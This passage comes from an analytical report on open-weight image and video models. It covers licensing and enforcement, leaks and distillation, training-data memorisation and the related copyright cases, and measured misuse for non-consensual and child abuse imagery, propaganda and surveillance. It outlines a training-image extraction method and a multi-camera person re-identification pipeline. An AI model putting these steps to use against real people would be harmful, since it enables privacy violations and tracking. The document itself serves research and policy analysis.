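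The victim can't enforce the licence either. The FLUX licence expressly gives no rights to third parties, so a woman whose likeness has been abused has to rely on other law or persuade Black Forest Labs to sue. The company would have to pay for the case and could expect little money from it.

Some businesses fall between the two cases, such as a website that sells sexual images made with FLUX. It has customers and income, like the Lyon company, but its owners are anonymous. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models and escalates them if necessary. A licence helps because the developer can tell a hosting or payment company that the site has no right to use the model. That may close the site, though its owners keep the weights and can open another.

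The FLUX licence is a workable way to collect money from known deployers and make them use filters, so Black Forest Labs is right about businesses that operate openly. But Kamachee and colleagues are right about private misuse. The licence is a poor safeguard against people who make abusive images at home, and a developer shouldn't count it as one when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

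### What developers gain from opening and closing

A developer that gives away weights loses some customers who would have paid for each picture, but gains users and free labour. Black Forest Labs says its founders contributed to three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total. When it released FLUX 3 Image Klein, several independent programs supported the model on the first day, including tools for training adapters. Each adapter made for a model gives other users a reason to choose that model.

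The company then sells rights that its free non-commercial licence withholds. Its packages limit the number of images, users and web domains. Agencies can work for three named clients and pay more for each additional one. The company also sells the right to train other models on images made with FLUX, which the free licence prohibits if those models would compete with FLUX.

Businesses seem to buy weights mainly to fine-tune a model and keep their data in-house, rather than to save money. Black Forest Labs advertises this on its sales page with the line "Weights give you control." The company charges from $0.009 for a picture from FLUX 3 Image Klein on its own servers, so 100,000 small pictures cost about $900. At the 2025 price, a licence to make that many on the customer's machines cost $999, plus the cost of the machines. The comparison is rough because the two prices are from different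 years and cover different models.

Users objected in 2024 when Stability AI tightened its licence terms. It had allowed free commercial use of the first Stable Diffusion models, but released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium that June under a non-commercial licence. Small businesses had to subscribe for $20 a month, with a limit of 6,000 images. Civitai temporarily banned everything based on the model so its lawyers could review the licence. It worried that Stability AI might claim control over other models trained on Stable Diffusion 3 pictures, and that a future owner of the company could use that control aggressively. The model's poor pictures of people made users angrier.

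On 5 July, less than a month after the release, Stability AI (2024) issued the community licence, which allowed free use below $1 million in revenue and dropped the image limit. Civitai later lifted its ban. In a Hugging Face post, *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, one user still objected to the company's talk of open-source principles, arguing that a revenue limit breaks them. This is correct under the usual definition of open source. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, found the revenue limit still in place in July 2026.

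No court was involved in this dispute. Stability AI needed people to make adapters and tools for its model, but those people could keep using older versions. Any developer that tightens its terms after an open release faces the same constraint.

Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its newer models. It published Wan2.2 under Apache 2.0 in July 2025 but offered Wan2.5 only as a hosted service that September. It returned to open weights with version 2.1 of Qwen-Image, but under a research licence. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it earns money when customers run models on its servers. Open weights spread its technology but let customers run it on a competitor's machines. A research licence is a compromise that lets people study and test the model while Alibaba keeps the right to charge businesses.

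### Leaks and imitation

A developer that keeps its weights on a server avoids most of these enforcement problems, as long as nobody else gets a copy. NovelAI is an American company that sells subscriptions for writing stories and making pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, an intruder stole its source code and models, which soon spread through file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran the anime model at home without paying and mixed its weights into new models. NovelAI had trade-secret claims against the intruder and anyone who knowingly used the stolen files, but these were of little practical use against thousands of anonymous users.

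Because of the break-in, NovelAI also lost control over how people used the model. A leak has much the same effect as a deliberate release, except that the developer cannot add safeguards or choose the terms beforehand.

Private licensing increases the number of places a model can leak from. In January 2024 a language model from Mistral appeared online without permission. The company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it and the copy carried a watermark. A developer can use a watermark to identify the customer responsible and a contract to recover damages, but neither can retrieve the file. The same risk applies when Black Forest Labs licenses FLUX weights to companies that run them on their own infrastructure.

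Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without getting its weights, by training another model on its pictures and the prompts used to make them. In 2025 Junying Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate ShareGPT-4o-Image, a set of about 91,000 examples. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on this set in six hours with eight graphics processors. The new model made better pictures than Janus-Pro and could also edit existing pictures, which Janus-Pro couldn't do.

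Many developers' terms prohibit using generated pictures to train competing models. These terms bind the customer who made the pictures but may not bind a stranger who finds them on a public website. Black Forest Labs would have particular difficulty stopping that stranger, since it claims no ownership of FLUX pictures, and a picture made entirely by AI has no copyright in the United States. A hosting company can look for accounts that request unusually large numbers of varied pictures, but a competitor can spread its requests over many accounts or use pictures that others have already published.

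A competitor gains less from imitating a model than from getting its leaked weights. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 91,000 examples from GPT-4o, but this did not reproduce GPT-4o, and the examples can't cover everything it can draw. The imitator also needs a capable model to start from, which is much easier to find when other developers publish theirs.

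## Whether the weights contain other people's works

Photographers and artists whose pictures a developer used to train a model might have a claim over the model's weights, even if the developer itself owns no copyright in them. If the weights contain copies of those pictures, publishing the weights also distributes the pictures, and every download makes more copies. If they don't, an artist can still object to how the developer trained the model or to a particular picture it generates, but publishing the weights doesn't give her a further claim.

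### Training, memorising, imitating and storing

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a lighthouse online and a developer trains a model on it. People use the word "copying" for several different things that might follow:

- Training on the picture. The developer downloads it and uses it to adjust the weights. This makes copies on the developer's disks and in its processors' memory, which it can delete afterwards.
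- Memorising it. The finished model can produce a near-identical version.
- Imitating it. The model produces a new lighthouse with similar light or composition that doesn't match any one training picture.
- Storing it. The weights hold the picture in some form, much as a compressed file does.

Training always involves some copying. Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a picture, but it is harder to settle whether the model also stores it, because nobody can see the picture by inspecting the weights.

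### The search for copies in Stable Diffusion

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for memorised pictures. They measured how far apart two pictures a and b are with

ℓ₂(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

where d is the number of values in each picture and every value lies between 0 and 1. Identical pictures score 0. In one example, a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the training picture and the model's version are 0.031 apart, so their values typically differ by about 3% of the full range. The model also drew a recognisable Barack Obama, but that picture was more than 0.3 from every training picture, so the researchers didn't count it as memorised.

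The search had four steps:

1. The researchers turned the model's 160 million training pictures into CLIP embeddings and looked for pictures whose embeddings nearly matched.
2. They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and generated 500 new ones from each caption, 175 million in all.
3. They compared the 500 pictures for each caption with one another. The model starts from different random noise each time, so its pictures normally differ. If at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers flagged them as probably memorised. Plain backgrounds can make unrelated pictures look alike, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the tile that differed most.
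4. They checked the flagged pictures against the training data.

They found 109 near copies, or about one for every 3,200 pictures they targeted. The rate for an ordinary picture is probably much lower, since they targeted pictures they expected the model to have memorised. But the model may have memorised more than 109 pictures, because the search covered only a small part of the training data and ignored partial copies.

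### Why duplicated pictures are at risk

In training, each picture moves the weights slightly towards values that would help to reconstruct it, while other pictures move them in other directions. A picture that appears once has little effect, but one that appears hundreds of times moves the weights the same way repeatedly, until reproducing it closely becomes an efficient way to reduce the training error. Unusual pictures are also more likely to be reproduced, because the model can't use patterns learned from other pictures to reconstruct them. Both sides accepted roughly this explanation in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the main British case on the subject.

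*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that models don't always memorise duplicated images, and that removing duplicates doesn't always prevent memorisation. Webster found that some newer systems trained on deduplicated data still reproduced most of a training picture while changing certain details. A shop might, for instance, use the same photograph of a sofa with many different fabrics. A program that looks for duplicates may not flag these pictures, but the model is still trained on the same sofa hundreds of times.

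Webster extracted training pictures from several models, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney, which is available only as a hosted service. These measurements are from 2023, so they can't show how much FLUX or Qwen-Image has memorised.

The size of the weights limits how much a model can store. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up 3.44 gigabytes, or about 21 bytes for each of the 160 million training pictures, enough for 21 letters of plain text. The model can't hold all of the pictures, but 21 bytes is an average, and it could use far more of its capacity on a few of them.

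The same calculation gives a very different result for an adapter. A 40-megabyte adapter trained on 20 pictures has 2 megabytes for each, more than many photograph files. Training for 2,000 steps with one picture at a time also uses each picture 100 times. Abdalla and colleagues saw copying of training pictures when they fine-tuned a protected version of Stable Diffusion on Van Gogh's paintings. People who make adapters usually try to avoid this, because an adapter that only repeats its training pictures isn't much use. Nobody appears to have counted how many shared adapters still copy their training pictures.

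### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and businesses, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. By the end of the trial it had dropped its claims about training and about the pictures Stable Diffusion generates. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

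Getty still had a claim about the model itself. British law prohibits a business from importing or distributing an article that it has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". An imported article can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that the weights don't contain its photographs, but argued that the weights met this test because making them had involved copying the photographs.

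Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an "article" needn't be a physical object, so a downloaded file can be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. Both sides relied on a 2004 case brought by Sony, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held a game. Stability AI's processors had held Getty's photographs during training, but the weights never had. The judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

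Her reasoning covers training but not memorisation. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of some training pictures, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. A photographer whose picture was among the 109 could bring a stronger case. British law treats storing a work electronically "in any medium" as copying, and the photographer could argue that weights able to regenerate the picture also store it.

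In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in a short ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She considered the meaning of "infringing copy" a new and important point on which reasonable lawyers might differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

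If Getty wins, a model that has memorised nothing could still be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it. Stability AI would then have few factual defences left for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. The judge found that the company had distributed both models in the UK, perhaps in millions of downloads, and knew that the training data was taken from the web without the owners' consent.

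### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos". According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA argued that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o as language models and didn't involve pictures.

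The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics in the training data and decided that the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. It concluded that the parameters contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the model holds them only as probabilities. A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. For the memorised lyrics, the probability of the right token was often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

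OpenAI also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works in order to analyse them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but found that it does not cover training that leaves the lyrics in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

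Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to something that happens incidentally in training. Mai and colleagues, considering whether weights count as abuse images in criminal law, raise the related difficulty that a zip file corresponds exactly to the picture inside it, while weights encode a function with many possible outputs. But if anyone can get a songwriter's lyrics out of a model with a simple request, it shouldn't matter to her that the model can also write other things. The court's approach is more convincing for works that a model reproduces reliably than for works it reproduces once in thousands of attempts.

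The British and German rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA showed that the models had memorised its songs and Getty showed nothing similar for its photographs. Under the Munich reasoning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably contain copies of at least the clearest of the 109 pictures, and publishing its weights in Germany would distribute those copies. Copying is harder to judge in pictures than in lyrics, which a court can compare word by word. With a picture, the court would have to decide how much a sofa can change before the picture stops being a copy.

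### The American artists' case

The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023, and later added Runway as a defendant. They argue that the models contain their works in some form, and that distributing a model therefore distributes the works. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found this claim plausible enough for the case to continue. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he noted that the claim depends on whether the models contain the works, and left that question for summary judgment, when a judge can decide issues without a trial.

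That hearing has moved from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 at Andersen's request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Sarah Andersens copyright lawsuit the 1st filed v AI companies* (2026). Even if the artists prove that the models contain their works, the companies can argue fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. If the court rules for the companies on fair use, it might not decide whether the weights contain the artists' works.

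Other American cases may reach the question of whether the weights contain other people's works first. Getty is also suing Stability AI in California over more than 12 million photographs, and most of its claims survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

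### Looking for copies in open and hosted models

An artist who suspects that Stable Diffusion has memorised her work can download the model and test it without asking Stability AI. If she generates 500 images from the caption of each of 20 pictures, a home computer that takes four seconds per image will finish in about 11 hours. She can also add noise to one of her pictures and measure how accurately the model removes it. An unusually small error suggests that the picture was in the training data.

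On a hosted service, the same 10,000 pictures would cost about $90 at Black Forest Labs' price for FLUX 3 Image Klein, so the cost wouldn't stop her. But the company could block her prompts, close her account or change the model before she finished, and she couldn't run the noise test. Some works can still be extracted from hosted models, as Webster did with pictures from Midjourney and GEMA did with its lyrics from ChatGPT. A court can also order a company to disclose its training records, though the artist has to sue first.

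Open weights also help less if the developer keeps its training data secret. Webster says it's fairly easy to show that Stable Diffusion was trained on a particular picture, because the training set is known. FLUX.2 [dev] has open weights but no published list of data sources. Without one, an artist could still find a near copy of her picture, but she would have trouble showing that the developer had trained on a picture the model didn't reproduce.

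### After a developer loses

OpenAI runs its own models, so it can filter the nine songs out of ChatGPT's answers and eventually replace the models that memorised them. Stability AI could block the prompts in Getty's examples only on its own services.

Getty did win a limited trade mark claim, because pictures from some earlier versions of Stable Diffusion carried imitations of its watermarks. Stability AI argued that its users were responsible, but the judge found that only Stability AI had meaningful control over whether the watermarks appeared, according to the British law firm Wiggin (2025). The company gave the court an undertaking and had retired all those versions by December 2025, though downloaded copies still work.

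A developer that publishes weights may also be liable in the UK where a rival that trained the same model on the same photographs, but only hosts it abroad, is not. The High Court found that a British user who downloads a model imports it, but one who uses DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted service, receives no copy because the servers are abroad. Getty's claim over DreamStudio would therefore have failed even if the model had been an infringing copy, as Getty argued.

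A company that hosts its model faces more legal risk from what the model generates, because the company produces every answer itself. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, though the court doesn't have to follow its adviser. Google can at least reduce that risk with a filter.

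### Adding a living artist's style

Copyright protects particular pictures but generally not a style. An illustrator therefore has a weak claim over a new picture that resembles her work only in style. She may have a stronger claim against someone who trained an adapter on her work, because that person copied her pictures to train it and the adapter may have memorised some of them.

In 2022 the American writer Andy Baio described how a student had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, and published the result on Hugging Face. Training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Mengert hadn't agreed to it, and couldn't have given permission for many of the pictures, because clients such as Disney owned the rights.

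Removing an artist's style from the base model, as Gandikota and colleagues did with Van Gogh's, wouldn't prevent users from adding it back. Stable Diffusion 2.0 responded much less to the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter whose name was popular in prompts for the first version. By 2023 a user had published an adapter that restored his style.

A hosted service can make it harder to imitate an artist's style. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it made the service refuse requests for the style of a living artist. It still allowed the styles of studios, and users soon made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive. Users can also describe a style without naming anyone or, if the service accepts reference pictures, attach an artist's work, which the provider may not recognise.

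## Recorded misuse of open image and video generators

Misuse here means making content that harms someone or breaks the law. An explicit picture of an invented adult doesn't count, even if the model's licence forbids it. People use open models to make sexual images of others without their consent and images of child abuse. They also use them to imitate the work of artists, who object to this.

### Capability, use and harm

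Evidence about misuse can concern three different things:

- capability, or what a model or tool can produce;
- use, or what people actually make with it;
- harm, or what happens to someone as a result.

In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) found 420 face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores and tested the 155 that worked and could combine any two pictures. Using AI-generated pictures, they checked whether each app would put a clothed person's face on a nude body. About 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard against this, although none advertised this use. Someone could clearly abuse these apps, but the test didn't measure how many people have done so.

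Capability is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can run the tests themselves. Use is harder to observe, especially with open weights, but some people share models and pictures where researchers can count them. Harm is much harder to measure, because a woman may never learn that a fake image of her exists, or may tell nobody if she does. Mai and colleagues add that controlled trials are difficult because the material is illegal. Most published figures therefore describe capability or use.

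### Downloadable models of real people

In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted models made to depict a particular real person. They searched the descriptions and other metadata of models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000, most of them on Civitai. About 96% depicted women. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Many were LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion or FLUX, which a hobbyist could train on as few as 20 photographs.

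The count measures how many models were available for download. Hawkins and colleagues couldn't see what people made with them, and one download could lead to no pictures or to thousands. Many of the descriptions hinted at a sexual purpose, but a fan could also use an adapter of an actor for a harmless parody. The count predates Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people, so it doesn't describe what the site offers now.

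### Explicit material from ten video models

Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which open video models people use disproportionately for explicit material. In late 2025 they searched for the names of ten popular model families on six Reddit forums (three ordinary and three explicit), on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models, and recorded the number of results for each search.

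A popular model will turn up often in any search, so they compared each model's share of the explicit results with its share of the ordinary ones:

ratio = (model's share of explicit results) / (model's share of ordinary results)

A ratio of 1 means that a model is as prominent in explicit material as in ordinary material. These are the results for Alibaba's Wan 2.x:

| What they counted | Share of ordinary results | Share of explicit results | Ratio |
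|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 15.79% | 40.08% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.20% | 61.96% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.62% | 94.08% | 1.04 |

Wan 2.x was the only family with a ratio above 1 in all three comparisons. Its ratio for videos is close to 1 partly because Wan accounted for 90.62% of the ordinary videos from these models on Civitai, so the ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.10.

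The results for other models were less consistent. LTX-Video, for example, had a ratio of 2.33 for models on Civitai and the archive but 0.04 on Reddit. The size of Wan's lead is also uncertain, because a footnote in the paper gives its Reddit ratio as 1.39 instead of 2.54 without explanation.

Search counts measure use only loosely, because a search for a model's name also finds questions, complaints and unrelated posts, especially when the name is an ordinary word, as with NVIDIA's Cosmos. Kamachee and colleagues also had to assume that people who make NCII favour the same models as people who make explicit material in general, because searching for NCII itself would have been legally and ethically risky. The assumption is plausible, but their figures don't distinguish videos of real people from videos of invented ones. Their comparison of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 has the same weakness.

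### Requests on 4chan

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, got closer to actual misuse by collecting the images themselves. They studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people post a photograph of someone and ask others to turn it into sexual imagery. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, a period of 41 days, they collected 80,366 posts with 49,874 images and videos. They sorted these as follows:

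1. A classifier removed images that weren't sexually explicit.
2. Hive, a commercial detector, picked out the images that AI had generated. A second detector, which the researchers trained themselves, looked for real photographs that someone had altered to undress the person.
3. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 videos and found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content. They therefore counted all 8,203 videos.
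4. Google's Gemini judged whether the person shown was a celebrity, and a second Gemini agent checked the answer.

This left 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, 24,105 items in total. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of all items and 60.3% of the videos. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier studies and conclude that the abuse has spread from public figures to people in users' own social circles.

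Part of the difference arises because one earlier study covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule. The two percentages therefore can't show how quickly the choice of targets has changed. Targets who aren't celebrities also aren't necessarily the requester's acquaintances. They may include minor influencers, because the researchers counted influencers as celebrities only if they had more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

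Errors in the celebrity classifier matter less. It classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. Even if all its mistakes had gone in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities would be between about 44% and 68%.

Of the 16,876 requests that the researchers identified, 74.7% were for people who weren't celebrities. The researchers matched 22.6% of all requests to a reply, but the share that received one is probably higher because their method relied mostly on recognising faces.

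Hawkins's count of models would miss most of these people. Users of the board shared links to 864 explicit adapters of particular individuals, 98.6% of which depicted female celebrities. Few people would bother to publish an adapter of a private person, and newer tools can work from a single photograph without one. The number of adapters online is therefore a better measure of the risk to celebrities than to private people.

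A few producers made much of the material. The researchers found that 61 users who posted under a name, and had each posted at least five items, together posted 4,981, about a fifth of the total. One of them posted 780, or 19 a day. Most people on the board post anonymously, so the total number of producers is unknown. But if a small, skilled group fills most of the requests, a safeguard that stops beginners may do little to reduce the amount of material posted there.

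### AI-generated child abuse images found online

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In 2025 its analysts found and assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

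That modest rise combines two very different trends. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports that the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362%. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, gives a later count of 3,443. The three extra videos raise the increase to 26,385% because the starting number is so small. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

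The number of images, by contrast, seems to have fallen. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of them images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 4,512 images in 2025, while subtracting the videos from the IWF's total gives 4,586. Either number would mean a drop of about 35%.

From January to June 2026 the IWF assessed 6,310 abuse images made with AI, already 40% above its count for all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 12,600, or 2.8 times the total for 2025.

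These numbers depend on where analysts look and whether they can recognise AI-generated images. Many of these images used to look overly polished, but analysts found in 2025 that they could no longer rely on that look to identify them, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. A home computer can produce thousands of pictures a day, so a single offender could account for a large part of a year's total. The figures are good evidence that the material is spreading, but they don't measure the number of offenders or victims.

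### Reports to the CyberTipline

In the United States, companies and the public report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million reports for 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of them, and these contained nothing investigators could act on. NCMEC later explained that they concerned possible abuse material Amazon had detected in datasets for training AI. Without Amazon's reports, the total is a little over 400,000, about six times the number in 2024.

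The reporting form made the misunderstanding more likely. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that a company ticks the same box for known abuse images in training data, a text prompt that asks for abuse images, and newly generated material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now divides the 2025 reports, without Amazon's 1.1 million, into more useful groups:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
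|---|---|
| Abuse material in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users putting abuse material into an AI tool or altering it, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
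| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | More than 200,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the reports clearly concerned someone who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. The true share is probably higher, because about half of the reports contained too little information to classify. One report can also include many files. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files labelled about 11,000.

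The CyberTipline probably undercounts misuse of open models compared with hosted ones, because no company monitors models that people run at home. That misuse appears in the figures only if another person or company finds the pictures.

### Identified victims

One figure that comes closer to measuring harm is NCMEC's count of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated abuse material for 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

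British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Daffalla and colleagues cite Wired and Indicator's count of publicly reported incidents, which found that fake intimate images had affected more than 600 students at 90 schools since 2023.

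These numbers include only people who came forward or were identified, so they are much smaller than the counts of files and are best read as minimums. They also leave out people whose existing abuse images offenders have altered with AI, which NCMEC describes as victimising them again.

### Which model made the image?

None of these counts of children's images or victims is broken down by model, so a developer couldn't tell from the IWF's published total how many of the 6,310 images came from its own model.

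Tracing an individual image is also difficult, because people who share abusive images rarely disclose how they made them, as Mai and colleagues note, and many images have no watermark. Cui and colleagues instead used a detector, Hive, to estimate the source of the 4chan material from the pictures themselves. Hive ranks the models most likely to have made a picture, and they accepted the top-ranked model. For each video, they tested five frames and took the most common result. They left out the 2,363 altered photographs because detectors often mistake these for real ones.

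Hive attributed 42.4% of the remaining images to Stable Diffusion models and 15.3% to FLUX. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Together, these four families account for about 13,900 of the 21,742 items, or 64%.

That is a reasonable estimate of the share from open models on this board, but it could be too low or too high. Some of the other 36% may come from open models outside the four families. FLUX and Wan are also available as hosted services, and Hive's results don't show where a model ran. Hive's top match may also be wrong, particularly if the model was heavily fine-tuned.

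The share made with open models could be very different elsewhere. Regular producers who use a forum to swap advice on hardware and adapter training are likely to favour open models, whereas people used Grok, a hosted model, to make an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Apps that undress people in photographs are harder to classify because they can run an open model on their own servers without telling users.

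No comparable percentage exists for child sexual abuse material. Stable Diffusion 1.5 derivatives are popular in the dark-web communities that Thorn studied, so open models probably produce most of the AI-generated material there. Their share of all abusive images, including those that teenagers make with an app, is not yet known.

### Fraud and political deception

There is much less evidence that open visual models are used in fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Public accounts of the case didn't identify the software. Many other deepfake frauds rely on voices cloned with audio models.

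One of the better-documented political cases is Operation Overload, a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that researchers at Reset Tech and Check First studied in 2025. An image detector gave a 99% likelihood that FLUX had made several of the campaign's pictures, including fake scenes of migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. But the propagandists could have used a hosted version of FLUX, so the case doesn't show that they needed the weights.

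Hosted models have also produced well-known political fakes, such as the Midjourney pictures of Donald Trump being arrested that circulated in March 2023. A fake picture of a riot can look like an ordinary news photograph, so a hosted service's filter may not block it. Propagandists therefore probably need open weights less than people who make sexual images that most hosted services refuse to produce.

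## Surveillance and military use of open recognition models

A filter can block an abusive picture because the picture itself is harmful, but a recognition model's output gives a filter much less evidence of harm. That output may be an embedding, a match between two pictures, or a mask that marks an object's outline. The outline of a person looks the same whether a hospital is checking if a patient has fallen or a secret police force is tracking a dissident. An output filter can't separate these uses because they differ in who runs the model and what they do with the result.

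### Following one individual across cameras

Suppose someone wants to follow one person through footage from several cameras. General-purpose models can do most of the work:

1. A detector finds the people in each frame and draws a box around each one.
2. A segmentation model such as SAM 3, the 2025 version of Meta's Segment Anything Model, outlines each person and follows the outline from frame to frame.
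3. A feature extractor such as DINOv3 turns each cropped figure into an embedding.
4. A program compares embeddings from different cameras and treats those that are close enough as the same person. This step is called re-identification.

The result is a record of where an unnamed person went. To learn the person's name, the operator needs another source of information, such as a database of identified faces.

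In *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026), Yang and Hostens of Cornell built nearly the same chain to monitor the health of individual pigs. They tested it on overhead video of eight pigs in a pen. They compressed SAM 3's image encoder from 446 million parameters to 41 million, and calculated that the whole system would then fit on a small computer in a barn. The compressed tracker scored 96.15% on a measure of how consistently it kept each pig's identity, less than a point below the full SAM 3. A classifier using DINOv3's embeddings recognised nine behaviours, such as eating and sleeping, with 97.34% accuracy.

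Yang and Hostens have proposed but not tested the re-identification step, which would recognise the same pig from one day to the next. They estimate that it would need about 94 megabytes of storage per animal per year. At that rate, a year of records on 10,000 people would take up 940 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The chain has no parts that are specific to pigs, though it would need fresh testing on people in crowded streets.

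Researchers are already combining these models to re-identify people. *DRFormer* (2026) uses DINO for fine details and CLIP for the picture's general meaning. Its impact statement says there are many possible consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML, a large machine-learning conference, offers authors this stock sentence, so it is better evidence of what the conference expects than of what this team thinks.

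### From research papers to surveillance patents

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how often computer-vision research contributes to surveillance technology. Their 2025 study in *Nature* covered more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reproduces the publisher's press release. The papers date from 1990 to 2020, and the number that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

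The researchers also examined a random sample of 100 papers and patents by hand, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. According to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, they chose manual review partly because the field's jargon hides its subject, so that a paper on "object detection" may be about detecting people.

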